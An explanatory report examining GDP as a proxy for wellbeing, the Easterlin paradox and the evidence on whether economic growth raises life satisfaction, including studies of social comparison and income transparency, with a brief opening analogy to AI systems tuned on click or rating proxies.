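# Economic growth, stalled life satisfaction and the optimisation of proxies by AI

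## What GDP and life-satisfaction surveys measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Governments, investors and newspapers commonly treat its growth as the main sign of whether a country is doing well. Since the 1970s, economists have compared GDP with surveys that ask people to rate their own lives. In several countries, GDP per person has risen for decades while those ratings have stayed almost flat. The economist Richard Easterlin first described this pattern in 1974, using American data, and economists now call it the Easterlin paradox.

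The gap is part of a wider problem, which is that people who cannot measure what they care about measure something close to it and act on the measurement. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the same when they tune a system to win clicks or good ratings as stand-ins for usefulness to its users.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure, which this report calls the aim. Suppose someone who wants to get fitter buys a step counter. Fitness is the aim and the daily step count is the proxy, and for the first few months both rise. Later the count may keep rising only because the owner now wears the counter while cooking and washing up. This is a stall, in which the proxy rises and the aim stays the same. If the owner instead walks on a sore knee to reach 12,000 steps a day until the knee gives out, the count rises and fitness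 falls, which is a reversal. Statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, which is known as Goodhart's law, but a proxy can also stop tracking its aim when nobody is targeting it.

### What GDP includes and leaves out

To avoid counting the same thing twice, statisticians count only final goods and services, or equivalently they add up what each producer makes minus what it uses up in making it. Flour enters the total once, inside the price of the bread. BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives both versions. The same total also comes out of adding up spending:

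GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

BEA's *What is GDP?* (2020) explains that imports are subtracted because the first three items already include money that people, firms and governments spend on foreign goods. Real GDP is the same total adjusted for inflation. Real GDP per person, the figure that matters for most of what follows, is that adjusted total divided by the population. It is an average, so it rises by the same amount whether a year's growth goes to everyone or only to the richest tenth.

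The BEA primer lists some productive work that GDP omits: the care parents give their own children, volunteering, and illegal activity. The first omission is large. A parent who takes a job and pays a neighbour to mind the children adds to GDP twice, through the job and through the neighbour's fee, though the children get about as much care as before. Free online services are a newer gap. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, notes in *Counting What Counts* (2026) that measures built on market transactions do not capture these services well. It expects much of their value to stay outside headline GDP even after statisticians adopt new international rules. GDP also includes much spending that people would rather avoid, such as repairs after a flood.

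### How a measure of output came to stand for progress

In 1932, during the Great Depression, the US Senate had no timely official estimate of the economy's output. A resolution from Senator Robert La Follette required the Department of Commerce to supply one, according to BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), and the report reached the Senate in January 1934. The economist Simon Kuznets directed the work, which measured national income, a forerunner of GDP. *National Income, 1929-1932* (1934) put the fall in national income over those three years at 53 per cent. Prices had also fallen, and after a rough allowance for that, Kuznets thought the volume of output had shrunk by 30 to 40 per cent.

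Kuznets also told the senators that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above". The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP 2026) includes the words "as defined above" when quoting this sentence, but the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP omits them. They matter because Kuznets believed that a different definition could come closer to measuring welfare. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reprints examples he gave in the same report of mistaken inferences: that a 30 per cent fall in national income means an equal fall in welfare, or that a country with twice another's income is twice "as well off".

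Kuznets preferred a definition quite unlike modern GDP. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012), a history of the early estimates, describes it as the net value of what individuals receive from production. It would leave out "regrettable necessities", costs people bear only because of how the economy runs, such as the fare for commuting into a growing city. It would add unpaid household work, once there was a sound way to value it. In 1937 Kuznets also wanted to subtract armaments, according to a passage that Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* takes from Diane Coyle's history of GDP.

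The war settled the matter the other way. By early 1942 the American government needed to know how much war production the economy could support. Many analysts subtracted the $56 billion that the White House planned to spend on defence in 1943 from projected national income of $110 billion, and concluded that everything else would have to shrink from $81 billion to $54 billion. Milton Gilbert, who ran the Commerce Department's estimates, thought this far too pessimistic. National income excluded business taxes, which could help pay for the war, and deducted the full wear and tear of machinery, whose replacement could wait. Gilbert's new measure, gross national product (GNP), counted both amounts. (GNP differs from GDP mainly in counting what a country's residents produce, at home or abroad.) On Gilbert's figures, as Kane reports them, 42 per cent of the extra war output could come from more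 workers, longer hours and higher productivity. Only about 10 per cent had to come out of civilian government spending and everyday household goods and services.

Kuznets objected that a total that included all government spending would rise whenever the government spent more, whether or not anyone was better off. Gilbert replied that statisticians using GNP did not have to judge which spending was beneficial. Kuznets was right that any measure meant to capture more than the volume of transactions needs some view of what the economy is for. But a statistical office that had to decide whether a warship or a bus fare benefited people would have struggled to produce a figure that everyone accepted. Gilbert's approach made agreement easier by not trying to measure welfare, but people continued to treat GNP as a measure of it.

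Governments had reasons to pursue growth. The Employment Act of 1946 gave the US government a role in steadying the economy, and GNP was the available measure. Resilience's *Undoing the Ideology of Growth* dates the worldwide adoption of economic expansion as a key policy goal to the late 1940s and early 1950s, driven by European reconstruction and Cold War rivalry. Schmelzer's *The Hegemony of Growth* traces how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, helped turn ways of measuring growth into international norms. Growth did pay for hospitals and schools, and in that sense it was a sensible proxy for wellbeing. But a consultation draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the United Nations rulebook for compiling GDP, acknowledges that people use the figure as an indicator of wellbeing despite the "routine advice" of the statisticians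 who compile it.

### Asking people about their lives

If output is the proxy, checking it requires an independent measure of the aim, such as surveys of subjective wellbeing. OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) defines subjective wellbeing as the ways people experience and evaluate their own lives, and divides it into three parts: life evaluation, a considered judgement of one's life; affect, a person's feelings and moods over a particular period; and eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile. By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys.

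Most research on growth relies on three questions, all of them life evaluations. Easterlin and O'Connor, in *The Easterlin Paradox*, give the wordings.

- **Overall happiness.** "Taking all things together, how would you say things are these days", with a choice of very happy, pretty happy or not too happy.
- **Life satisfaction.** After the words "All things considered", the interviewer asks "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" The answer is a number from 1 (dissatisfied) to 10 (satisfied). The OECD's version runs from 0 to 10.
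- **The Cantril ladder.** People place their life on a ladder whose bottom rung, 0, is the worst life possible for them and whose top rung, 10, is the best.

To measure mood, the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) asks people how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, on a scale from "at all" to "all of the time". Because anyone's yesterday may have been unusual, the OECD advises against using these questions in samples below 2,000 people. Answers about mood can easily differ from evaluations of life as a whole. For example, the parent of a newborn may report a miserable yesterday and a very good life. Easterlin and O'Connor use only life evaluations because, they argue, these track income more closely and so give the paradox a harder test.

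They also find that the three evaluative questions give similar results for changes over time. In comparisons between countries at a single date, however, income is more strongly linked to the ladder than to life satisfaction, so it matters which question a study used. The question's position in the survey matters too. The OECD recommends asking about life satisfaction near the start, and never straight after questions on health or household finances, which could influence the answer.

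Four sources supply most of the data. The country counts below cover places with more than a million people and at least 12 years of data by 2019.

| Survey | Start and frequency | Coverage | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey with European Values Study | 1981, at irregular intervals | 67 countries, series of 12 to 39 years | Life satisfaction, 1 to 10 |
| Gallup World Poll | 2005, yearly | 123 countries, series of 12 to 15 years | Cantril ladder, 0 to 10 |
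| Eurobarometer | Early 1970s, twice a year | European Union member states | Life satisfaction, four possible answers |
| US General Social Survey | 1972 | United States | Overall happiness, three possible answers |

None of these surveys is ideal. The two oldest cover only Europe and the United States and use coarse scales, so a modest improvement in someone's life may not change their answer. Gallup covers the most countries but has run for the shortest time.

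A life-satisfaction score out of ten is also a proxy for how well someone's life is going. Flat scores over time could mean that lives have not improved, or that people now mean something different by a 7.

### Reading the two together

Researchers can compare income with satisfaction in two ways. A cross-section compares many people or countries at one moment. The richer ones report more satisfaction, a finding Easterlin and O'Connor regard as settled. A time series follows one country over the years to check whether satisfaction rises as it gets richer. A link in the cross-section does not guarantee one in the time series. Someone may be satisfied because they earn more than their neighbours, and growth that raises everyone's income together leaves that comparison unchanged.

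Within a time series, the long-run trend also differs from the short-run fluctuations around it. In the recession of 2007 to 2009, American happiness fell to the lowest level recorded up to then, and it improved as the economy recovered. Coyle has argued that because recessions make people miserable, it is silly to deny that rising GDP makes them happier. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that this confuses short-run fluctuations with the long-run trend. Satisfaction can fall in every slump and recover in every boom while its trend stays level, even as income trends upward. Their reply is logically sound, but it doesn't establish what the trends actually are. They want long series for the same reason, because a survey that began at the bottom of a slump and stopped at the next peak would make the recovery look like a trend.

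Researchers fit a straight line to each country's satisfaction scores, and its slope gives the trend in points per year. They then check whether satisfaction tends to rise faster in countries with higher average yearly growth in real GDP per person.

How steep should the line be? Economists usually enter income as a logarithm, because an extra $1,000 seems to matter far more to a poor household than to a rich one:

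satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

Here b is the number of points associated with a rise of one log unit in income, which means multiplying income by about 2.7. If b is 0.4, doubling income adds 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whether income rises from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra $1,000 adds about 0.04 points at an income of $10,000 and 0.004 at $100,000. Satisfaction keeps rising with income, but each further 0.3 points requires another doubling.

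If the slope of 0.4 held over time as well as between countries, satisfaction in an economy growing at 2 per cent a year would rise by about 0.008 points a year, and each additional percentage point of growth would add roughly 0.004 more. Suppose two surveys are taken ten years apart, each with 1,000 people chosen at random, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.18 points either way, more than double the 0.08 that a decade of growth should have added. Two surveys a decade apart in a single country can therefore hardly distinguish a stall from the slow rise implied by the cross-section.

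## Whether decades of economic growth raise life satisfaction

When Easterlin wrote in 1974, the only long happiness series came from the United States. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox: Misconceptions about Economic Growth and Happiness*, quotes his summary that it showed a noticeable swing but "little indication of any net trend up or down". Easterlin also compared countries at a single date. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) report in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* that he called the link between national income and average happiness "ambiguous" and thought that any link was small. Within each country, though, richer people were clearly happier than poorer ones.

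That version did not last, because surveys of more countries showed that richer ones were happier on average, and by 1995 Easterlin accepted this. The evidence over time still stood, and he extended it to more countries in 1995 and to poor countries in 2010, when he and his co-authors also specified that they meant long-run trends, not booms and slumps. O'Connor regards these changes as refinements that followed the data. A less friendly reading is that Easterlin weakened the claim wherever the data contradicted it. Under either reading, the modern claim is that countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run do not report faster gains in satisfaction, which is specific enough to test.

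The paradox is the claim that life satisfaction has not risen faster in countries where incomes have risen faster. Satisfaction can still rise under this claim, and over the long run it has done so in most countries with usable data. Easterlin and O'Connor point out that when income and satisfaction both rise in one country, the two may be unrelated. They are less strict when satisfaction stays flat, and count Japan from 1958 to 1987 and China from 1990 to 2015 as evidence for the paradox. But growth could have raised satisfaction in Japan while something else lowered it by as much. Separating the effect of growth from other influences requires comparing many countries.

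### Comparing long-run trends

Easterlin and O'Connor plot each country's satisfaction trend against its growth rate between the first survey and the last, and fit a line through the points:

trend in satisfaction = a + β × growth rate

The slope β is the extra annual rise in satisfaction, in points, associated with each extra percentage point of growth. Ireland's income per person, for example, grew by 4.8 per cent a year between 1981 and 2008, and its satisfaction rose by 0.002 points a year. Spain's income per person grew more slowly, by 2.9 per cent a year between 1981 and 2017, but its satisfaction rose faster, by 0.019 points a year. If pairs like this are common, β will be close to zero.

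Easterlin and O'Connor find almost no relationship between a country's long-run growth rate and its trend in life satisfaction. Each extra percentage point of annual growth is associated with an extra rise in satisfaction of 0.001 points a year across 54 countries in the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, whose series average 28 years. The figure is 0.002 across 96 countries in the Gallup World Poll, over about 14 years. At those rates, a country that permanently raised its growth by one percentage point would take 1,000 years, or 500 on the Gallup figure, to gain one extra point of satisfaction. Differences in growth account for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in satisfaction trends in the longer data and 1 per cent in the Gallup data.

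Changes to the questionnaires do not seem to explain this. In a few waves, a question about household finances came just before the one on life satisfaction, or the top of the scale read "completely satisfied" instead of "satisfied". Both changes tend to lower the answers. Easterlin and O'Connor adjusted for them and got much the same result. They also cite Stefano Bartolini and Francesco Sarracino, who found that the link between GDP and happiness weakens as the period lengthens and is no longer statistically significant at 15 years or more.

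### Countries whose surveys began after a collapse

The 54 countries exclude 13 post-communist countries that had long enough data series, among them Romania, Slovenia, Georgia and Ukraine. Including them raises the slope from 0.001 to 0.005. Adding the 27 post-communist countries in the Gallup data raises that slope from 0.002 to 0.006, which is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

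The argument for leaving them out is that their surveys missed the collapse in output around 1990, when people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and childcare along with their incomes. Easterlin and O'Connor call these 13 countries "expansion-only" because the surveys began near the bottom of the slump or after it, and so recorded only the recovery. Satisfaction in these countries rose by an average of 0.092 points a year, and growth averaged 5.1 per cent. In ten other transition countries, where the surveys cover most or all of the cycle, the averages were 0.036 points and 2.9 per cent. Adding the 13 countries, with their high growth and fast-rising satisfaction, tilts the line upwards.

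Comparing the 13 countries with each other gives better evidence for Easterlin and O'Connor's view. If growth were driving the recovery in satisfaction, the countries that grew faster should have recovered faster, but they did not. Easterlin and O'Connor estimate that the 13 shared a rise of about 0.135 points a year that was unrelated to their growth rates. This rise looks more like the result of a social upheaval ending than of GDP growth.

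But they apply the rule unevenly. In the Gallup data they drop every country they class as in transition, including China, even though its output did not collapse in the 1990s and they keep it in the longer data. The 13 excluded series average 22 years, compared with 14 for the Gallup series they accept, so the excluded series were not too short to use. They also keep Iraq, whose surveys began in 2004, the year after the American-led invasion.

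The slope also depends on the minimum length of a series. When Easterlin and O'Connor accept Gallup series of 10 years instead of 12, the slope without transition countries rises from 0.002 to 0.005. They take this as a sign that short-run swings are affecting the result, but the change comes entirely from adding eight countries. Two of them are Yemen and the Central African Republic, where income and satisfaction both fell during years of war.

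### Statistical significance and the size of the effect

Stevenson and Wolfers objected that some researchers had treated the lack of a statistically significant link between economic growth and life satisfaction as proof that no link existed. Surveys were few and noisy, so a real link could easily fail to reach significance. They instead estimated how steeply satisfaction rose with income as countries grew, and compared that slope with the slopes between individuals and between countries. They estimated that all three were similar. They also found no income beyond which satisfaction stopped rising with the logarithm of income, whereas the economist Richard Layard had put such a threshold at about $15,000 a head.

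Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010) tested this in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*. If people judge their lives by comparing their income with their fellow citizens', a rise in everyone's income should raise satisfaction much less than the same rise for one person. They found that the two raised satisfaction by about the same amount. However, both papers acknowledge that their estimates over time are far less certain than their other estimates.

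Easterlin and O'Connor reply that Sacks and colleagues worked with series too short to show a trend. Sacks and colleagues stopped at the fourth wave of the World Values Survey, which left most countries with about a decade of data, although a fifth wave was available before their final version appeared. They also cut the Eurobarometer, which runs for 30 years or more in some countries, into ten-year pieces. Even then, the Eurobarometer slope was not statistically significant. These complaints are fair, but they leave open the question of size, which also applies to Easterlin and O'Connor's own slope of 0.001.

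In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) compare 1.5 million Gallup respondents with others in the same country. Allowing for survey year, age, sex, work, education, marriage and health, they find that one log unit of income is associated with 0.4 more points on the Cantril ladder. If growth worked as income does between individuals, they should have found a slope of about 0.004 points a year for each extra percentage point of growth.

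In the 2022 version of their study, Easterlin and O'Connor print 0.002 in brackets beside the slope of 0.001 without explaining it. In the tables of the 2020 version, they label it as a robust standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate. Two standard errors either side of the slope give a 95 per cent range of −0.003 to 0.005, which includes the predicted 0.004.

Rounding could matter with numbers this small. Recalculating the regression from the country figures that Easterlin and O'Connor publish gives a slope of about 0.0007, a standard error of about 0.0024 and a range of −0.004 to 0.0056. The predicted value is still within this range, so the "nil" result cannot rule out that growth raises satisfaction by as much as income does between individuals, or that it has a modest harmful effect.

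The table compares Easterlin and O'Connor's four main estimates with two predictions based on gradients from Oparina and colleagues. The second prediction uses the steeper gradient, 0.75, which Oparina and colleagues find between countries without controlling for anything else.

| Comparison | Extra points a year per extra percentage point of growth | Approximate 95% range | Years to gain one point |
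|---|---|---|---|
| Values surveys, 54 countries, expansion-only countries left out | 0.001 | −0.003 to 0.005 | 1,000 |
| Values surveys, all 67 countries | 0.005 | −0.001 to 0.011 | 200 |
| Gallup, 96 countries, transition countries left out | 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | 500 |
| Gallup, all 123 countries | 0.006 | 0.000 to 0.012 | 170 |
| Prediction from the gradient between individuals | 0.004 | | 250 |
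| Prediction from the gradient between countries | 0.0075 | | 130 |

The 54-country slope also depends heavily on a few countries. Without Iraq, it rises from 0.0007 to about 0.0024. Without Pakistan, where three surveys show satisfaction rising by an improbable 0.175 points a year, the slope falls to just below zero.

The longer data seem to exclude the steeper prediction of 0.0075. This supports the paradox in its strict sense, because satisfaction has not followed growth as closely as the gap between rich and poor countries would suggest. The support is not conclusive, because the gradient of 0.75 comes from the Cantril ladder, while the values surveys ask about life satisfaction, which is less strongly linked to income in comparisons between countries.

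A simpler calculation gives firmer evidence of a stall in rich countries. In the 23 developed countries in the values surveys, income per person grew by 2.3 per cent a year over an average of 31 years. At a gradient of 0.4, satisfaction should have risen by more than a quarter of a point, but it rose by about 0.06. If the 23 trends are independent of one another, a shortfall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Either growth raised satisfaction less in these countries than income does for individuals, or something else lowered satisfaction, and the average does not show which.

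### Whether the effect is too small to matter

In *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, Clark and Senik (2010) thought the dispute over national growth was about whether the coefficient relating growth to life satisfaction is "too small to matter". O'Connor argues that it is. Even the largest estimate in O'Connor's joint study with Easterlin, a slope of 0.01, implies that a country would have to grow one percentage point faster for about 100 years to gain one point of life satisfaction.

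O'Connor treats as negligible an estimate that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take a century to raise life satisfaction by one point on the ladder. The gradient between individuals, which nobody in this debate disputes, implies a wait of 250 years. O'Connor's estimate is therefore two and a half times as large as the effect people usually have in mind when they say that richer people are more satisfied. The wait is long mostly because one percentage point accumulates slowly. After 100 years it makes a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and being 2.7 times as rich as a compatriot is associated with only 0.4 points more on the ladder.

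Suppose a country grows at 3 per cent a year for 30 years instead of 1 per cent. If each extra percentage point of growth raises life satisfaction by 0.004 points a year, its people end up 0.24 points more satisfied on average. In Oparina and colleagues' data, being married or living with a partner is associated with a gain of 0.16 points and being unemployed with a loss of 0.45. A gain of 0.24 for an entire population would be worth having. At Easterlin and O'Connor's slope of 0.001, the gain would be 0.06, which few people would notice. Their data are compatible with both figures.

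### Rich countries, poor countries and the choice of controls

Oparina and colleagues approach the question differently. Instead of fitting one trend per country, they use each country's yearly averages in the Gallup data from 2009 to 2019:

satisfaction = b × ln(GDP per person) + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as Denmark and Togo, and the year effect removes changes that all countries share. The coefficient b then shows whether a country's satisfaction is higher in years when its income is higher. It is in the same units as the gradient of 0.4.

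For all countries together, b is about 0.6 and statistically significant. Oparina and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the paradox at the world level. They then split the countries by income and add controls, first for age, sex, unemployment, education, marriage and health problems, and then for five "social variables": social support (having someone to count on), healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity, and perceived corruption. Standard errors are in brackets.

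| Country group | Country and year effects only | With personal characteristics | With social variables as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.89 (0.32) | 0.82 (0.35) | 1.09 (0.45) |
| Lower-middle income | 1.88 (0.77) | 2.34 (0.57) | 2.34 (0.61) |
| Upper-middle income | 0.55 (0.06) | 0.59 (0.04) | 0.37 (0.09) |
| High income | 1.21 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.55) | 0.27 (0.45) |

Oparina and colleagues find that satisfaction rises with income in low-income countries, whichever controls they use. In high-income countries they find no significant effect, with or without the social variables. But without controls the high-income estimate is 1.21, three times the gradient between individuals, and it is insignificant only because it is so imprecise. With every control included, the 95 per cent range still runs from about −0.6 to 1.2. Oparina and colleagues say their results for rich countries are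 compatible with a substantial effect in either direction. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimate for developed countries is also imprecise. When they let the slope differ between groups in the Gallup data, the estimate is 0.007, nearly double the predicted 0.004, with a standard error as large as the estimate itself.

The social variables matter more when Oparina and colleagues compare countries with one another than when they follow each country over time. Among high-income countries, adding these variables to the comparison cuts the income gradient from 1.14 to 0.22. Whether this drop means that income was not responsible for higher satisfaction depends on what causes what. If growth pays for better hospitals, and people become more satisfied because they live longer in good health, then holding healthy life expectancy constant removes part of growth's effect from the estimate. But if honest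 government makes a country richer and separately makes its people more satisfied, then leaving out corruption overstates the effect of growth.

Oparina and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the Gallup data which of these is happening, and it is probably some of both. In most countries healthy life expectancy rose along with GDP, steeply in poor countries and only slightly in rich ones. People also tended to report more freedom and less corruption as their countries grew richer. Social support and generosity followed no clear pattern. Growth could therefore plausibly raise life satisfaction at least by improving health, and more so in poor countries.

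The estimates with social controls are therefore unsuitable for judging whether growth raises satisfaction by any route. They show only whether extra income helps when health, trust and freedom stay the same. That matters to a rich country considering a policy that would raise incomes but worsen health or social support, and Oparina and colleagues see no strong case for such a policy in their data.

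Four of the five social variables come from the same people who rate their lives, so a respondent in a good mood may give cheerful answers to everything. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, checked for this by splitting each country's respondents at random and using one half's answers to explain the other half's ratings. The coefficients shrank by less than 6 per cent. This largely addresses bias from individual moods, but the test would not detect a mood shared by a whole country.

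O'Connor's more basic objection is that removing country averages still leaves yearly ups and downs, so the coefficient may mostly show that people feel worse in recessions and better in recoveries, which Easterlin never denied. Oparina and colleagues control for unemployment, which helps only in part, and they accept that 11 years is a short period. Eight of the 13 expansion-only countries on their list belong to the lower-middle-income group, which has the steepest slope. O'Connor adds that the Cantril ladder may make people think of wealth and power, which would strengthen its link to GDP.

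O'Connor also disputes that growth raises life satisfaction in poor countries over the long run. In the Gallup data, the slope relating satisfaction to growth was smaller for 71 less-developed countries than for developed ones, and neither slope was statistically significant. India's satisfaction stagnated during rapid growth, and Brazil's rose only modestly while its GDP per person more than doubled. Nigeria was the poorest country in the values surveys in 1990, and by O'Connor's figures its income had more than quintupled by 2012 while satisfaction fell.

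The Nigerian figures look doubtful. Easterlin and O'Connor list growth in income per person of 6.0 per cent a year from 1990 to 2018, but only 1.5 per cent from 2006 to 2019. Both can be right only if income per person grew by more than 9 per cent a year between 1990 and 2006, which would have been one of the fastest expansions anywhere. Without Nigeria, the 54-country slope rises from 0.0007 to about 0.0018. Random errors in growth rates also tend to flatten a fitted line, and the national accounts of poor countries probably contain more of them. So it is reasonable to accept that satisfaction in poor countries rises in years when income does, but how much of the gain lasts remains uncertain.

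### Where satisfaction has risen and fallen

Helliwell and colleagues use Gallup surveys to compare average ladder scores in 2023–2025 with those in 2006–2010 for 136 countries. Scores rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Twenty-one countries gained a point or more, most of them in Central and Eastern Europe. Serbia, Bulgaria, Georgia, Latvia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina gained the most. China, Viet Nam, the Philippines and Togo also made large gains. Eight countries lost more than a point: Afghanistan, Malawi, Lebanon, Jordan, Venezuela, Botswana, Egypt and Yemen. Most of these are in or near zones of major conflict.

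Changes this large are hard to attribute to income. At a gradient of 0.4, a country would have to become 12 times as rich to gain a point. Serbia's income per person grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, which should have added about 0.16 points, but on Easterlin and O'Connor's trend it gained about 1.6. Sixteen years of growth at 2 per cent a year should add 0.13 points, which is less than the smallest gain that Helliwell and colleagues count as significant, 0.15. Even if growth had exactly the effect that the individual gradient implies, other causes would still determine most countries' places in a ranking by change in life satisfaction.

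One of the clearer patterns is that life satisfaction has converged within Europe. In 2008–2010 people in the former East Germany rated their lives almost half a point lower than other Germans did, and by 2023–2025 the difference had disappeared. Among the Western industrial countries, life satisfaction fell significantly in fifteen and rose significantly in only four (Portugal, Iceland, Germany and Finland). People under 25 account for much of the decline in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

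GDP per person rose in most of these countries, so the recent Western record is closer to a reversal than to a stall. But that description depends on the starting date and the survey question. In the United States, satisfaction fell both in the values surveys between 1981 and 2017 and in the Gallup data from 2006 to 2019. In France, it rose by about half a point in the values surveys between 1981 and 2018 but fell by about 0.3 on the Gallup ladder between 2005 and 2019.

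## Comparison, adaptation and the side effects of growth

Life satisfaction in the 23 developed countries in the values surveys rose by about 0.06 points over three decades, while the gradient between individuals implies a rise of 0.29. People may have come to use the scale differently. Economists have also proposed reasons why the gain might really have been that small: people care how their income compares with other people's, they get used to what they have, or growth damages other things they value.

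### Why equal rises can cancel

Easterlin and O'Connor regard social comparison as the main reason for the paradox. People judge their income against a reference income, which is often what the people around them earn. A simple version is:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(own income) − c × ln(reference income)

Here b is the gain from one more log unit of a person's own income, and c is the loss when the reference income rises by one log unit. If all incomes rise in the same proportion, each log unit adds only b − c.

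Suppose Anna and Ben each earn $30,000, both compare themselves with the average of the two, and b and c are both 0.4. Anna's pay then doubles to $60,000, which raises the average to $45,000. Anna's satisfaction rises by 0.12 points and Ben's falls by 0.16, although Ben's pay has not changed. If Ben's pay doubles too, the average reaches $60,000 and both return to their original satisfaction, despite earning twice as much. If c were 0.2, comparison would cancel only half the gain from higher pay, and both would end up 0.14 points higher than they started.

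Comparison with others explains why, in any one year, rich people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country. It does not explain why rich countries are more satisfied than poor ones, since most people presumably compare themselves with others nearby. O'Connor explains the difference between countries with what Easterlin called the head-start hypothesis. The countries of north-western Europe that industrialised first also had strong institutions and more education. More than a century after industrialising, they were the first to adopt policies for stable employment, worker protection and social insurance. Higher incomes and higher satisfaction therefore reached countries in roughly the same order, without satisfaction depending directly on GDP.

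That may be right, but then comparison explains only part of the pattern. If comparison were incomplete, with c smaller than b, richer countries would be somewhat more satisfied even without a head start. Incomplete comparison could not explain the whole pattern either, because the gradient between countries (0.75) is steeper than the gradient between individuals (0.4), and b − c cannot exceed b.

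If a rise in everyone's income raised satisfaction as much as the same rise for one person, that would be strong evidence against the comparison account, but the estimates by Sacks and colleagues are too imprecise to show whether it does. A more direct test is to hold people's own income fixed and see whether their satisfaction changes when others earn more, or when they learn that others do.

### Richer neighbours and better-paid colleagues

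*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) matched a survey of American households from 1987–88 and 1992–94 with earnings in their local areas, averaging 144,000 inhabitants. Luttmer predicted each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and what those jobs paid in other states, so that a local event, such as a factory closing, was less likely to distort the results by lowering both earnings and happiness.

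Luttmer's main sample had 8,944 observations of people who were married or living with a partner, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Happiness was 0.21 points lower for each additional log unit of neighbours' earnings and 0.12 points higher for each additional log unit of own household income. The income figure is probably too low, because people report their incomes inaccurately and Luttmer also controlled for the value of their homes. When Luttmer dropped the housing controls and used the couple's occupations to predict their income, the gain from own income rose to 0.37 and the loss from neighbours' earnings to 0.28.

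On these estimates, about three-quarters of the benefit of a pay rise disappears if the neighbours get the same rise. Applying that fraction to the 23 developed countries reduces the expected gain from 0.29 points to 0.07, very close to the 0.06 they reported. But the estimates are too imprecise to give this match much weight. Luttmer could not statistically distinguish the sizes of the two effects, so the cancellation could be complete or well below three-quarters.

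Areas with high earnings differ in many other ways, and Luttmer checked several. If expensive housing explained the effect, renters should have suffered more than owners, but they did not. The effect was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, but not among those who often saw friends from elsewhere. People with richer neighbours also worried more about paying their bills and argued more with their spouses about money. This suggests they had not merely raised their standard for calling themselves happy, although they did not score significantly higher on an index of depression.

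The results are weaker for changes over time. When Luttmer controlled for fixed differences between individuals, the effect stayed about the same size but was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Restricting that test to people who had not moved made the estimate too imprecise to be useful. Yet this restricted test most resembles growth, because it follows the same people in the same place as their neighbours get richer.

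*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found, using American Gallup data, that well-being was higher where people in the same ZIP code had higher incomes, but lower where people in the wider metropolitan area did. The paper distinguishes four ways in which other people's income could matter: better public goods, a higher cost of living, a signal about one's own future income, and direct feelings such as envy or goodwill. A rich neighbourhood may have good schools and parks, and a rich region may have high rents. Luttmer's result could mix several of these effects, because the areas studied are far bigger than a typical ZIP code. The loss Luttmer found remained, though smaller, in a test designed to rule out local prices.

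A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a Californian newspaper, put the pay of state employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site, and surveyed all staff a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent. Four-fifths of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department, so the email changed what people knew about pay without changing anyone's pay.

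Learning that colleagues earn more could make someone feel underpaid, or lead them to expect a raise. Among the 6,411 people analysed, the email made those paid below the median for their department and type of job less satisfied, lowering their score on an index of satisfaction with work and pay by a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who were very likely to look for another job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median became no more satisfied. Many recipients never looked at the site, so the estimated effect on those whom the email prompted to look is about 3.6 times as large.

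Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and the response rate was slightly lower among those who had received the email. But the two groups of respondents were similar in age, sex, length of service and pay, so selection seems unlikely to have produced the result. A larger limitation is that the experiment measured job satisfaction, not life satisfaction. We also cannot infer from it how much a pay rise would be worth if everyone received one.

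Card and colleagues also found that a person's rank in the department mattered more than the size of the pay gap. Growth cannot raise everyone's rank, so whatever part of satisfaction depends on rank will, on average, stay the same however rich a country becomes.

Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, studied what happened after Norway's tax records became easy to search online in 2001, which let people look up what their neighbours earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia estimated that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 per cent. If income mattered only for what it buys, making it public should not have changed either gap much. However, the paradox is about averages, which can stay the same even when these gaps widen.

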